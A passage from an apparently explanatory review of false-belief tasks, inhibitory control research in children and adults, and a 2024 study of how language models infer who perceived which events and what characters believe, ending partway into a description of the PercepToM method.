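# Inhibitory control failures in language models: why unperceived or outdated information enters the beliefs they attribute to others

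## False-belief tests and the meaning of inhibition

Theory of mind is the capacity to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists test one part of it with false-belief tasks, short stories in which something changes while a character is away, followed by a question about what that character now thinks. Researchers have also given these tasks to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many models have answered with the fact that the character missed. A model can make this mistake even if it correctly says, when asked, that the character was absent. Some researchers attribute this failure to weak inhibitory control, a term from psychology for the ability to hold back a response to information irrelevant to the task.

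The story below has the usual form. It comes from ToMi, a widely used collection of stories for testing language models, and *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) uses a version of it as an example.

| Line | Event | Who perceived it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liam comes into the front yard. | Liam |
| 2 | Jackson comes in. | Liam, Jackson |
| 3 | Owen comes in. | Liam, Jackson, Owen |
| 4 | A radish is lying in the crate. | Liam, Jackson, Owen |
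| 5 | Liam leaves the yard. | Liam, Jackson, Owen |
| 6 | Owen takes the radish out of the crate and puts it in a bottle. | Jackson, Owen |

The right-hand column follows from an assumption in ToMi stories. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perceptions to Beliefs* that a character can observe every object and event in the room he is in. Liam has left the room by line 6, so he misses the move, and nobody tells him about it afterwards.

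There are three questions about this story. The first is where the radish is, and the answer is the bottle. The second is whether Liam saw Owen move it, and the answer is no. The third is where Liam will look for it, and the answer is the crate, although the radish is no longer there.

To say whether Liam saw the move, a reader must infer which characters perceived each event, which Jung and colleagues call *perception inference*. To say where Liam will look, the reader must then infer what he believes from what he perceived, which they call *perception-to-belief inference*. Liam saw lines 1 to 5. He last learned about the radish in line 4, and nothing he saw later gives him a reason to change his mind, so he still believes it is in the crate, assuming he remembers what he saw and draws sensible conclusions from it. A reader who answers "the bottle" may have gone wrong at either step, by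 overlooking Liam's absence or by failing to use it, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

The question about where Liam will look is a *false-belief question*, meaning that the world has changed and the character has not perceived the change. Swapping lines 5 and 6, so that Owen moves the radish while Liam is still there, turns the same words into a *true-belief question*, whose correct answer is the bottle. Having someone tell the character about the change also produces a true-belief question. In FANToM, a collection of conversations among several people, a speaker who has been away sometimes rejoins the group and hears what the others discussed.

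The typical mistake on a false-belief question is a *reality error*, which is answering with the current state of the world ("the bottle" in the original story). When the character knows the current state, the typical mistake is an *outdated-value error*, which is attributing an earlier state to them. For example, if Liam had watched Owen move the radish, answering "the crate" would be an outdated-value error.

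Researchers need both true-belief and false-belief questions because a program could get all of one kind right with a crude strategy. A program that always named the radish's current location would get every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong. One that always named the first location would do the reverse, and anyone who looked only at its false-belief score would wrongly conclude that it understood other minds perfectly.

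ToMi also contains second-order questions about what one character thinks another believes, such as "Where does Owen think that Liam will look?" Owen saw Liam leave before the move, so the answer is again the crate.

### Where the test comes from

The reasoning behind the false-belief test predates the test itself. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in the title of a paper whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators considered what would count as evidence. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) retells their argument. Suppose one animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal searching for food. It may expect the other to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what the other believes. The radish story has the same problem if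 it stops after line 5, because a reader can correctly answer that Liam will look in the crate just by reporting where the radish is. Only after line 6 do Liam's belief and the radish's actual location lead to different answers, which is why a false-belief question must have a correct answer that differs from reality.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this argument into an experiment in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while he was away. They had to point to where he would look for it when he returned. In the version psychologists usually retell, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and his mother moves it to a drawer.

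PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces the study's abstract, which gives the results by age. No children aged three to four pointed to the original place in both stories, but 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. When four- to six-year-olds made a mistake, they had forgotten the original place in only about 20% of cases. Most remembered where the object had been but did not use that memory to predict where the character would search. Children who predicted the search correctly could usually reason further from the character's false belief. In 85% of cases, they also expected the character to send a friend to the original place and a rival to the new one.

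Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task in 1985 so that they could give it to autistic children. In their version, Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. Four of 20 autistic children answered correctly, compared with 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis and 12 of 14 with Down syndrome. The Sally–Anne story became the standard form of the test, and ToMi copies its structure of an object, two containers and a character who leaves.

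Psychologists disagree about how much a child's answer reveals. Bloom and German point out that the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail related tasks in which nobody has a false belief. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes it, and asks what the photograph shows. Bloom and German conclude that success on a false-belief task is informative about what a child understands, but failure may not be.

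Later work also casts some doubt on what passing the test shows. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes research that added a third location, which stayed empty throughout. Young children then guessed at chance between the two empty places. The researchers think that four- and five-year-olds reason by a rule of thumb that Maxi cannot see the chocolate, so he does not know where it is, and people who do not know always do the wrong thing. With two containers, the only wrong place to go is also the correct answer to the test. The radish story has the same weakness. A reader who reasoned "Liam doesn't know, so anywhere except the bottle" would answer "the crate" without working out what Liam believes.

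### Inhibitory control and the Stroop test

One proposed explanation is that children make these errors because they cannot yet hold back the answer that their own knowledge suggests. Psychologists use the term *curse of knowledge* for the influence of a person's own knowledge on their judgements about someone who knows less. Resisting this influence is an example of *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a response to irrelevant information while pursuing a goal.

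The classic demonstration of inhibition is a colour-naming task that involves no reasoning about other minds. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, gave 100 students sheets of colour names in which the ink never matched the word, so that "red" might appear in blue. The students had to name the ink and ignore the word. They took 110.3 seconds on average for 100 items, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they took when the same colours appeared as plain squares. In a companion experiment, 70 students read the words and ignored the ink, and the mismatch slowed them by only 2.3 seconds per hundred words, a difference too small to be reliable. Stroop attributed the slow colour naming to the habit of reading words. To name the ink, the students had to override this strong habit while the word remained in view.

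In *The Concept of Inhibition in Cognition*, MacLeod complains that psychologists use "inhibition" sometimes for a measured drop in performance and sometimes for a theory about its cause. He would use "interference" for the drop, relative to a suitable baseline, that occurs when people process irrelevant information, and "inhibition" for one mechanism that might explain it, the stopping or overriding of a mental process. The extra 47 seconds in Stroop's experiment are interference in this sense. The students may have suppressed the word, given extra weight to the colour, or waited until the slower colour name was ready, and nobody can tell which from the times alone. MacLeod repeats other psychologists' warning that the argument easily becomes circular when researchers explain interference by inhibition and then cite the interference as proof of inhibition. He also distinguishes mental inhibition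 from the inhibition of one nerve cell by another, which nobody disputes and which he thinks has no necessary connection with it.

The term "inhibition" needs the same care in research on language models. Jeon and Lee define it purely by behaviour, so a model inhibits if it answers correctly even though its input includes events unknown to the character. They explicitly make no claim about the model's internal mechanisms. By this definition, a model that reads all six lines and answers "the crate" has inhibited its response to line 6.

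The definition is easy to apply but lenient. A program that always named the first container would satisfy it on every false-belief question without inhibiting anything. True-belief questions would reveal this strategy, because the program would make outdated-value errors on them. However, correct answers to both kinds of question do not establish how a model produces them.

Jeon and Lee do argue that one technique, which they call *event hiding*, avoids the need for inhibition and should not count as a form of it. This technique removes events that a character did not perceive from the text before the model answers. Without line 6, the radish story contains only one location, so the model can answer "the crate" as a plain fact about the story. Jeon and Lee compare this to a participant in the Stroop test who rewrites the word "blue" as "red" so that it matches the ink.

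The point is sound, but event hiding also supplies something like the baseline MacLeod asks for, a use their comparison leaves out. If a model answers correctly without line 6 and wrongly with it, the difference measures how much the unseen event interferes. The baseline is imperfect because deleting the line also shortens the story and removes the only competing answer.

### Why the question arises for a language model

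A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the text that precedes it. Line 6 is therefore as available to the model as line 4 when it says where Liam will look. Like the child who watched the transfer, the model has more information than the character it must describe. The text doesn't say to ignore line 6 when answering questions about Liam, so the model has to infer this from line 5 and then apply it while the word "bottle" remains in its input. Jung and colleagues tested language models in this situation and concluded that they have weak inhibitory control when they infer beliefs.

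The parallel with the Stroop test is loose in at least two respects. Interference mainly slowed Stroop's students down. They were told to correct their mistakes, and those who left any uncorrected left an average of only 2.6 in 200 responses. Researchers score models on whether the answer is right, so a model's interference shows up as errors. The habit a model would have to overcome is also less obvious. Bloom and German, following Leslie, note that beliefs are normally true, so a child who assumes people will look where things are is usually right. A model trained on ordinary human writing may pick up a similar default, but this is a conjecture that correct and incorrect answers alone cannot confirm.

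Researchers have to examine a model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at an answer. Most current models contain many *attention heads*, components that move information from earlier words to the current position. Each head weights every earlier position and brings in more information from those with higher weights. At the end of the question about Liam, one head might draw mainly on the crate in line 4 and another on the bottle in line 6.

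*Activation patching* shows which of these components affect the answer. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a story, such as one where Liam leaves before the move and one where he leaves after it, and copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If the answer changes from "the crate" to "the bottle", the copied part carries information that the answer depends on.

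## Suppression in human belief reasoning

The idea that false-belief answers depend on inhibition began as a theory of how children answer correctly. Alan Leslie and Pamela Polizzi proposed two versions of it in 1998, and *Belief-desire reasoning as a process of selection* (Leslie, German and Polizzi, 2005) tested them against each other. Leslie and his colleagues studied success because a method that regularly produces the right answer has to meet strict requirements, whereas a child can fail in any number of ways.

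### A default that has to give way

The account starts from a default assumption, which Bloom and German take from Leslie, that other people's beliefs are true. Leslie and colleagues add that Sally's marble has only one real location, while a false belief could place it anywhere. Without further information, the state of the world supports only one guess about where Sally thinks the marble is, its real location.

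In the Sally–Anne story, thinking about Sally would automatically bring to the child's mind two places where she might believe the marble is, the box where it is now and the basket where she last saw it. The box starts out more prominent because it is the true location. A second process then reviews the two candidates and, if Sally's belief is false, inhibits the box until the basket is more prominent, so the child answers "the basket". If the inhibition is too weak, the box stays more prominent and the child makes a reality error. On this account, a three-year-old who points to the box does attribute a belief to Sally, the true belief that the marble is in the box.

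The word "inhibition" suggests a more specific mechanism than Leslie and colleagues propose. They say they could equally well speak of lowering an option's activation, or its subjective probability of being correct. They also leave open what triggers the inhibition, although they presume that recognising Sally's ignorance plays a part. Their core claim is that a favoured answer has to stop being the strongest option before the child can give the right one.

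### The character who wants to avoid the object

Their main evidence comes from a small change to the story. Sally wants to put a piece of fish in one of two boxes, but not the one containing a sick kitten, because eating the fish would make the kitten worse. While she is out fetching the fish, the kitten crawls into the other box. Sally will avoid the box where she thinks the kitten is, so she will take the fish to the box where the kitten really is.

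The table shows how belief and desire combine when the kitten starts in box A and moves to box B. The percentages come from experiments by Leslie and colleagues, each with 16 or 17 children per condition, nearly all aged four. Every child had passed a standard false-belief test beforehand.

| Did Sally see the move? | What she wants | Box she will choose | Children who answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
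| Yes | To find the kitten | B | Not tested |
| No | To find the kitten | A | All, on a similar story used to select them |
| Yes | To avoid the kitten | A | 94% and 100% in two experiments |
| No | To avoid the kitten | B | 12%, 50% and 25% in three experiments |

The children who failed the last version had just said correctly where Sally thought the kitten was, so they had some grasp of false belief. Yet they predicted that she would go to the empty box, as if she knew the kitten had moved. A pull towards the kitten's real location cannot explain this mistake, because in this version the real location is the right answer. Leslie and colleagues conclude that the default concerns what Sally believes, and is not just a tendency to point to the object's real location.

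The result is also evidence against the idea that children follow a rule of thumb that people who don't know something always do the wrong thing. A child who followed that rule would correctly expect Sally to put the fish in with the kitten.

Both versions of the theory explain the difficulty by a second inhibition. To work out which box Sally will avoid, the child must first attend to the kitten's box and then turn away from it. A false belief requires a turn of its own. Applying both inhibitions to box B would only push attention away from it more strongly, and the correct answer is B. The two models differ in how the child gets there:

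- In the first model, the child works out belief and desire at the same time, with a single pointer of attention that starts at B. The false belief calls for inhibiting B, and so does the wish to avoid the kitten. The two inhibitions have to cancel each other so that the pointer stays where it is.
- In the second model, the child works out the belief first, which inhibits B and moves the pointer to A. The wish to avoid the kitten then inhibits A and sends the pointer back to B, which the child has only just inhibited. Research on visual attention has found a similar resistance to returning to an inhibited location.

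The two models differ on whether adding the word "first" to the question should help. Three-year-olds do better on the standard test when asked where Sally will look *first*, perhaps because the wording draws attention to the original location and so reduces the inhibition needed. In the second model, a child who has just said where Sally thinks the kitten is can reuse that answer, so the wording should make no difference. In the first model, the child has to work out the belief again together with the desire, so the wording should help. Adding "first" raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 71% in the kitten story, and from 44% to 82% in a story about a man who always does the opposite of what he wants. Performance on the true-belief versions stayed high, so the children were not just naming the first location.

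Leslie and colleagues also checked whether the avoidance story was too complicated. In another false-belief story, a boy wanted to give a bone to a dog without spots, and two dogs swapped kennels in his absence. All 16 children passed, but only eight of them passed the kitten story. Both stories state the wish negatively, but in the dog story a child can pick out the plain white dog at once and follow it throughout. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the problem either, since performance was still only 25% in an experiment that included a reminder of Sally's wish just before the question.

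These experiments show convincingly that children find it hard to combine a false belief with a wish to avoid something. They are weaker evidence that inhibition is the reason, because nobody measured the children's inhibition separately. Researchers infer inhibition from the errors it is supposed to explain, which is the circularity MacLeod warns about.

### Measuring inhibition separately

Other researchers have avoided the circularity by measuring inhibition with tasks that do not involve beliefs. In one, a child has to say "night" when shown the sun and "day" when shown the moon. This is a *conflict* task, because the child must hold back one response and give another. A *delay* task only requires the child to wait before doing something tempting.

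Carlson and Moses (2001), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control and Children's Theory of Mind*, gave 107 three- and four-year-olds inhibition and theory-of-mind tasks over two sessions. Scores on the two sets of tasks correlated at .66, and the relation remained significant after controlling for age, gender, verbal ability, family size, motor sequencing ability, and performance on control tasks. Scores on conflict tasks predicted theory of mind over and above scores on delay tasks, but delay scores added nothing significant to conflict scores. That fits the theory, since conflict tasks and false-belief questions both require the child to replace one answer with another.

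Conflict tasks also require children to keep an unusual rule in mind, so working memory could explain the correlation. Carlson, Moses and Breton (2002) tested this in 47 children. Conflict scores predicted false-belief performance beyond age, working memory, intelligence and delay scores, and the last three were not significant predictors in the same analysis. However, conflict scores were related to working memory, and Carlson and colleagues suggest that false-belief performance depends on the combination of the two abilities. A similar study of 49 children, *Individual differences in executive functioning and theory of mind* (2004), found that two of three inhibition tasks predicted theory of mind after controls for age, vocabulary and planning ability.

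The broadest evidence covers *executive function*, a family of control abilities that includes inhibition, working memory and switching between rules. *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between executive function and false-belief performance that was similar across cultures. An earlier meta-analysis by Perner and Lang (1999) found an average effect of Cohen's *d* = 1.08, equivalent to a correlation of roughly .48. Carlson and Moses's correlation of .66, before any controls, is therefore relatively high.

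The association was also largely consistent across executive tasks. This weakens the case that inhibition has a special role, because if it were the only ability that mattered, the tasks that depend on it most should show a stronger association. The association did vary between types of false-belief task. Devine and Hughes also found that early executive function predicted later false-belief performance, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that children gain self-control by learning about minds, although a third ability that develops early could still contribute to both.

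According to *Can Changes in Inhibitory Control Explain Child-Level Theory of Mind Development?* (2020), a computer model of Leslie's theory can reproduce the difference between age groups by varying the strength of inhibition. But group averages can rise smoothly even if individual children change abruptly or go back and forth, so this evidence does not establish that growing inhibition explains how an individual child changes.

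### Testing children before their third birthday

If weak inhibition hides an understanding that young children already have, they should pass when the test requires less inhibition. Researchers tested this by removing the object from the scene, so that children no longer knew where it was. Children aged three and under then improved, but usually only to chance.

In *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task…*, Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) suspected that the question itself was a second obstacle, because a toddler has to interpret it, keep it in mind and produce a response while also keeping track of the character's belief. They read children a picture-book story in which Emma hides an apple in one of two containers and goes out to play. Her brother Ethan finds the apple and takes it away. During the story, the children practised answering two simple questions,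 "Where is Emma's apple?" and "Where is Emma's ball?", by pointing to one of two pictures. They then had to point to where Emma would look for her apple.

| Version of the task | Children who pointed to the correct container |
|---|---|
| Apple gone, two practice questions with two pictures each | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Apple gone, two practice questions with one picture each | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Apple gone, one practice question | 19 of 32 (59%) |
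| Apple gone, no practice questions | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Apple moved to the other container, two practice questions with two pictures each | 7 of 32 (22%) |

Only the first and last results differed reliably from chance, one above it and one below. In the version with one picture per practice question, 13 of the 16 older children succeeded, but only 6 of the 16 younger ones did. Setoh and colleagues conclude that toddlers understand false beliefs but cannot show it when the total demands exceed what they can handle. Even with practice, the children failed when they knew that the apple was in the other container, because they could not suppress that answer.

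The researchers excluded 24 children who did not point when asked, either in practice or in the test. Those children may have found the task hardest, which is one reason to treat the results with caution.

A more serious objection is that the successful children may not have been reasoning about belief. In *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?* (2017), Rubio-Fernández and colleagues argue that if inhibition and answering the question are both obstacles, easing either one should help. But practice did not help when the children knew that the apple was in the other container. They propose that practice with "where" questions led children to point to the last place they had seen the apple. If one obstacle is enough to make a child fail, removing the other will not help, which weakens the first argument. The proposed explanation is harder to dismiss because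 the last place the child saw the apple is also where Emma left it.

*Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age* (Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues, 2024) reviews the replies. The original researchers argue that a child using such a shortcut should rely on it more when the task is harder, yet children with less practice did worse. They also repeated the finding and extended it to false beliefs about what an object is, where a rule about locations doesn't apply.

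Independent researchers have also replicated the basic result. In Munich, 74% of 58 children aged 33 months chose the correct container. But only 5% of the same children fully succeeded, and 15% partly succeeded, on another false-belief test in which children under three had previously shown some competence. Whatever ability the Emma story measures does not carry over easily to another test.

Sodian and colleagues followed 75 children from Munich until they were 52 months old. Children who did well on the easy task at 33 months tended to do better on a test about a character who doesn't know that a sweet tube contains a toy pig. This held after controls for language and executive function. The early score did not predict performance on a test about an object's location, although that test resembles the Emma story more closely. The researchers attribute this to the location test's high executive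 demands. The result only partly supports their prediction that a continuous understanding of belief would show up on both tests. The sample had shrunk from 142, mainly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

More than 30 studies have suggested that infants take false beliefs into account, based on measures such as where they look or how long they look at an unexpected action. Several attempts to repeat these findings have failed. In one case, the original researchers repeated their task with a larger sample and found that it did not reliably make participants anticipate an action, even when no false belief was involved. A meta-analysis of 56 conditions found that infants responded correctly more often than incorrectly, but it found signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

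### Three explanations of the link

Psychologists draw different conclusions from this evidence because inhibition could matter at different points in a child's development.

On the *expression* account, which Leslie favours, young children have the concept of belief but their weak control prevents them from using it reliably. The best evidence for this would be that children who fail the standard test show the understanding on easier ones, and that those early successes predict later ones independently of executive function. Setoh and colleagues' results are evidence of the first kind, if the children really were thinking about Emma's belief. The Munich study provides some evidence of the second kind.

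On the *emergence* account, children need control to acquire the concept. A child who can never set aside her own view may have little chance to notice that other people's views differ. If this account is right, early control should predict later understanding, as Devine and Hughes found. But the same finding also fits the expression account, because children with good control at three will often still have it at four, when it helps them on the test. The emergence account would have stronger support if early control also predicted success on later tests that require hardly any inhibition.

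The remaining possibility is that three-year-olds lack the concept of belief and that inhibition is secondary. Suppressing their knowledge that the marble is in the box would not help children who cannot represent Sally as thinking it is in the basket. Most attempts to simplify the test have raised young children's scores only to chance, which supports this view. Chinese preschoolers and bilingual children tend to have unusually good inhibition, yet Setoh and colleagues acknowledge that young children in these groups do not score above chance on the standard test either. They reply that inhibition is only one of the test's demands, citing a large study of Chinese preschoolers in which working memory predicted false-belief performance but conflict inhibition did not.

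That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Researchers need to measure a task's demands before they see the result, or they could attribute any success at a given age to low demands and any failure to high ones. To better distinguish the accounts, they could use training to improve three-year-olds' inhibition, then give the children an easy and a standard false-belief test. Improvement on the standard test alone would suggest that inhibition helps children express what they know, while delayed improvement on both would suggest that it helps them learn. No improvement on either would favour the view that they lack the concept.

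Devine and Hughes settle on a hybrid of the expression and emergence accounts. This seems the most defensible reading of the correlations, though these cannot show how much each account contributes.

### Adults who have the concept

Adults understand false beliefs, but Birch and Bloom's work on the curse of knowledge suggests that they still have trouble setting aside what they know. Research on how people judge what others can see suggests the same. If adults do have this trouble, inhibition must matter for using the concept of false belief, and perhaps also for acquiring it.

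In the director task, a participant faces a partner, the director, across a set of shelves. Some compartments are open on both sides and others are closed on the director's side. The director asks the participant to move an object, using a description that also fits something only the participant can see. For example, the director might ask for the smallest candle when a closed compartment holds a smaller candle than any the director can see. The participant should ignore the hidden candle, since the director cannot mean it. Hartwright, Apperly and Hansen (2015), in *The special case of self-perspective inhibition in mental, but not non-mental, representation*, cite experiments of this kind by Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) as evidence that adults, like children, suffer interference from their own visual perspective. The director does not know about the hidden object but has no false belief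 about it, so the interference is not specific to false-belief questions.

Brain damage can make the problem much worse. In 2005, Dana Samson and colleagues reported on WBA, a patient with damage to the right frontal lobe. Hartwright and colleagues describe how WBA completed two versions of a task in which an object changes place while a character is away. In one version, WBA knew the object's new location and had difficulty saying where the character thought it was. In the other, WBA knew only that the object had moved, not where, and could answer correctly. Both versions require reasoning about a false belief, so the researchers concluded that WBA could still work out what others believed but could not resist interference from what WBA knew.

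The comparison uses the same logic as the Emma story and has a similar weakness. Hiding the new location removes a competing answer, but it also changes what the person has to keep in mind. The evidence also comes from a single case, WBA. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that failing the standard test always reflects a missing concept.

### Beliefs and photographs

Reality can interfere even when no other mind is involved. The photograph test that Bloom and German mention is the *false-photograph task*, which Deborah Zaitchik published in 1990. The experimenter moves an object while an instant picture of it develops out of sight, then asks the child where the object is in the photograph. Three-year-olds fail this test too. As in the Sally–Anne story, the right answer is an outdated location, and the child knows the current one. Because a photograph has no beliefs, at least some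 of the difficulty may come from reasoning about any record that no longer matches the world.

Brain researchers use the contrast to find regions that respond particularly to beliefs. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher compared brain activity while adults read stories about false beliefs and about outdated photographs. Hartwright and colleagues repeated the comparison with 21 adults and found the usual pattern, including stronger responses to the belief stories where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain.

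They mainly wanted to know what happens when the reader's own knowledge becomes more vivid, so they wrote each kind of story in two versions. In one belief story, Lorraine leaves her lunch money on a side table and her daughter puts it upstairs in her purse. In the matching story, Liz leaves her coffee money on a desk and her son puts it away "in the usual safe place". Readers of both stories know that the money has moved, but only Lorraine's story specifies where it is. The photograph stories varied in the same way. In one version, a speed camera captures a red car that someone later paints grey, and in the other, it captures a dark blue car that someone later paints "a bright colour".

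Participants made few mistakes, but they made almost three times as many when the story made the current state of the world explicit as when it left this vague. Errors on belief stories made up 1.85% of all trials when reality was explicit and 0.93% when it was vague, and errors on photograph stories made up 2.55% and 0.69%. Judged by behaviour alone, knowing the truth interfered with reasoning about both beliefs and photographs. The statistical analysis found no reliable difference between the two, either in overall errors or in how much the explicit version increased them.

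In the brain scans, the left *ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, a region low on the side of the frontal lobe, was more active when belief stories spelled out reality than when they left it vague. The researchers found no such difference for photograph stories. They argue that a belief is about the present world and can therefore be false, whereas a photograph remains an accurate record of the moment it was taken. Vivid details about the present would then compete more directly with a belief than with a photograph.

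Researchers disagree about whether the brain has a kind of inhibition used only for reasoning about other minds. Leslie and colleagues think it may, partly because of evidence from autism and brain damage. Hartwright and colleagues favor the view that belief stories draw on a general resource, since the same left frontal region also responds in many tasks that don't involve people. Earlier scanning studies that they review give mixed evidence. In one, false-belief scenarios with strong interference activated some of the same frontal areas as a task in which people had to withhold a button press. In another, part of the left frontal cortex responded to false beliefs but not to withholding a response.

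It is also uncertain whether the left frontal activity reflects suppression. WBA's damage was on the right, and Hartwright and colleagues suggest that the right side suppresses irrelevant information while the left side helps to retrieve relevant information when several items compete. Every story in their experiment contained an outdated state and a current one, so the need for suppression might have been similar throughout and cancelled out in the comparison. If so, the additional activity when people read about Lorraine may come from the effort of retrieving what she believes. The Stroop test also leaves it unclear whether suppression or retrieval is involved.

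## The 2024 experiment that gave models a list of who saw what

Jung and colleagues tested whether models that make reality errors fail at perception inference or at perception-to-belief inference. They asked eight language models who perceived each event in a story, then gave the models a correct list of perceivers and asked what a character believed. Most models could name the perceivers, but many still got beliefs wrong when given the list. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes the finding the same way.

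Jung and colleagues also deleted every event that the character had missed, and false-belief scores rose sharply. They concluded that models struggle to suppress irrelevant information, and linked this to research by Carlson and colleagues on inhibition in children. The comparison does not establish that conclusion, because deleting the events changes several things at once.

### The stories and conversations

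Half of the material came from ToMi, whose stories follow templates. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the templates sometimes omit a fact the reader needs. In one story, an object is in a basket. Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. ToMi's official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. People agreed with that answer 80% of the time when the object was a hat and the new container was a box, but only 20% of the time when they were an apple and a pantry, because a pantry is probably in the kitchen, where Ethan now is.

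Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, similarly object that ToMi does not clearly define what each character can perceive and lacks control conditions. Sclar and colleagues fixed part of the problem by adding sentences identifying the room each container is in. Jung and colleagues sampled 150 questions of each of four types from this version, covering first-order and second-order questions about true and false beliefs, and called the annotated set Percept-ToMi.

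To record who perceived each sentence, Jung and colleagues began with the output of SymbolicToM, a program Sclar and colleagues built to track characters' beliefs. It represents a story as a network of people, objects and places, and treats everyone connected to a new event as a witness. Jung and colleagues checked 50 of its outputs and found two recurring mistakes. The program marked everyone in the room as perceiving a character's private opinion, such as Olivia's love of a skirt, and marked nobody as perceiving some sentences about an object's location. They corrected both mistakes throughout the collection.

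In one of the resulting stories, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar with a pair of boots in a cupboard. Lucas leaves for the porch, and Ella moves the boots to a pantry. The annotation lists both of them as perceiving the boots in the cupboard and only Ella as perceiving the move. The correct answer to "Where will Lucas look for the boots?" is the cupboard.

The other half of the material came from FANToM, which Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built from 256 conversations among several people. They generated the conversations with a language model and paid human workers to check them. In their example, Kailey goes to get a coffee while the others discuss Linda's new golden retriever, so she doesn't know the breed when she comes back. In FANToM's true-belief conversations, someone tells the returning character what she missed.

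Jung and colleagues annotated the FANToM conversations by hand and called the result Percept-FANToM. They counted a character as hearing everything from when she first spoke until her last goodbye, even if someone said goodbye to her and began a new subject in the same utterance. One of the researchers did the annotation, and two of them had no disagreements when they checked 20 conversations.

FANToM's scoring is much stricter than ToMi's. On ToMi, the score is simply the share of questions a model answers correctly. On FANToM, Jung and colleagues used *set:ALL*, which gives credit only if a model gets five types of question right about the same piece of information:

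- Does Kailey believe that Linda has a golden retriever, or does she not know the breed?
- Who knows the answer to the question about the breed? (The model must list everyone who does and nobody else.)
- Does each character know the answer? (Yes or no.)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (Again, a complete list.)
- Does each character know this? (Yes or no.)

Kim and colleagues gave computer science graduate students 32 of these sets, without the yes-or-no questions, which would have been redundant after the lists. The students got everything right on 87.5% of them.

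### Naming the perceivers

The eight models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet; Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro; Meta's Llama-3 70B Instruct; and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. Their developers have since replaced them with much stronger models, so the scores describe the models of 2023 and 2024.

To test perception inference, Jung and colleagues asked each model for a JSON list with each sentence or utterance followed by the characters who perceived it. A model's accuracy was the share of entries with the right perceivers. The average accuracy was 0.781 on ToMi and 0.926 on FANToM.

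The ToMi average covers a wide range of scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.228 on true-belief stories and 0.585 on false-belief stories, and Gemini scored 0.425 and 0.733. The other six models averaged about 0.88. For each of these six, accuracy on the two types of story differed by less than 0.1, so Jung and colleagues reasoned that poor perception inference could not explain the models' trouble with false beliefs.

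This is persuasive for the best models and less so for the rest. The measure gives every sentence the same weight, although usually only a few decide the answer. The story about the boots has 12 sentences, so a model that wrongly included Lucas among the witnesses of the move would still score 0.917 if it got everything else right. Many other mistakes don't affect the answer. In a sample output from Jung and colleagues, the model leaves Ella out of the list of people who saw Lucas leave the cellar, which makes no difference to where Lucas thinks the boots are.

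The prompt also helped models by stating ToMi's rule about what characters can perceive. A model that can apply this rule when told to may not apply it when asked only where Lucas will look. The researchers had to supply the list of who saw what to find out whether models could use it.

### Answering with the list supplied

In the next test, the model received the correct JSON list instead of the story. The list still contained every event in order, along with who perceived it. In principle, a model could find the last entry about the boots that listed Lucas as a perceiver and answer "the cupboard".

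The list barely changed the average false-belief score on ToMi, which was 0.50 with the plain story and 0.52 with the list. Jung and colleagues took this as evidence that models have a limited ability to infer beliefs from perceptions. They acknowledged an exception for ToMi's true-belief questions, where the average rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

Percept-ToMi has equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief questions, so the average of a model's two scores is its overall accuracy. The list of who saw what raised that average for seven of the eight models. Claude 3 Haiku's false-belief score rose from 0.290 to 0.724, while its true-belief score fell from 0.730 to 0.480. GPT-4 Turbo's false-belief score fell slightly, but its true-belief score rose from 0.739 to 0.980. The list also changed which location the models tended to name, so the false-belief score alone cannot show whether their reasoning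 got better or worse.

The list helped much less on FANToM. No model scored above 0.045 on the false-belief sets, with or without the list. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the true-belief sets rose from 0.177 to 0.505, but its score on the false-belief sets stayed at zero. Answering as if everyone knew everything would produce this pattern. Kim and colleagues had already found that when models made mistakes in listing who knew something, they more often included people who didn't know it than left out people who did.

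Jung and colleagues also compared scores across models. Models that did well on ordinary belief questions also tended to do well when given the list, particularly on FANToM, where the correlations exceeded 0.6. Perception inference scores had little or no reliable relation to scores on belief questions. The researchers contrast this with human adults, whose belief reasoning depends on working out what others perceive. But the comparison covered only eight models, and their perception scores on FANToM all lay between 0.79 and 0.98, so even a real relation would have been hard to detect. The stronger correlation is also less informative because the two tests use the same questions.

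### PercepToM

Since the models were better at naming perceivers than at using the names, Jung and colleagues gave the second job to a simple program. Their method, PercepToM, has three steps:

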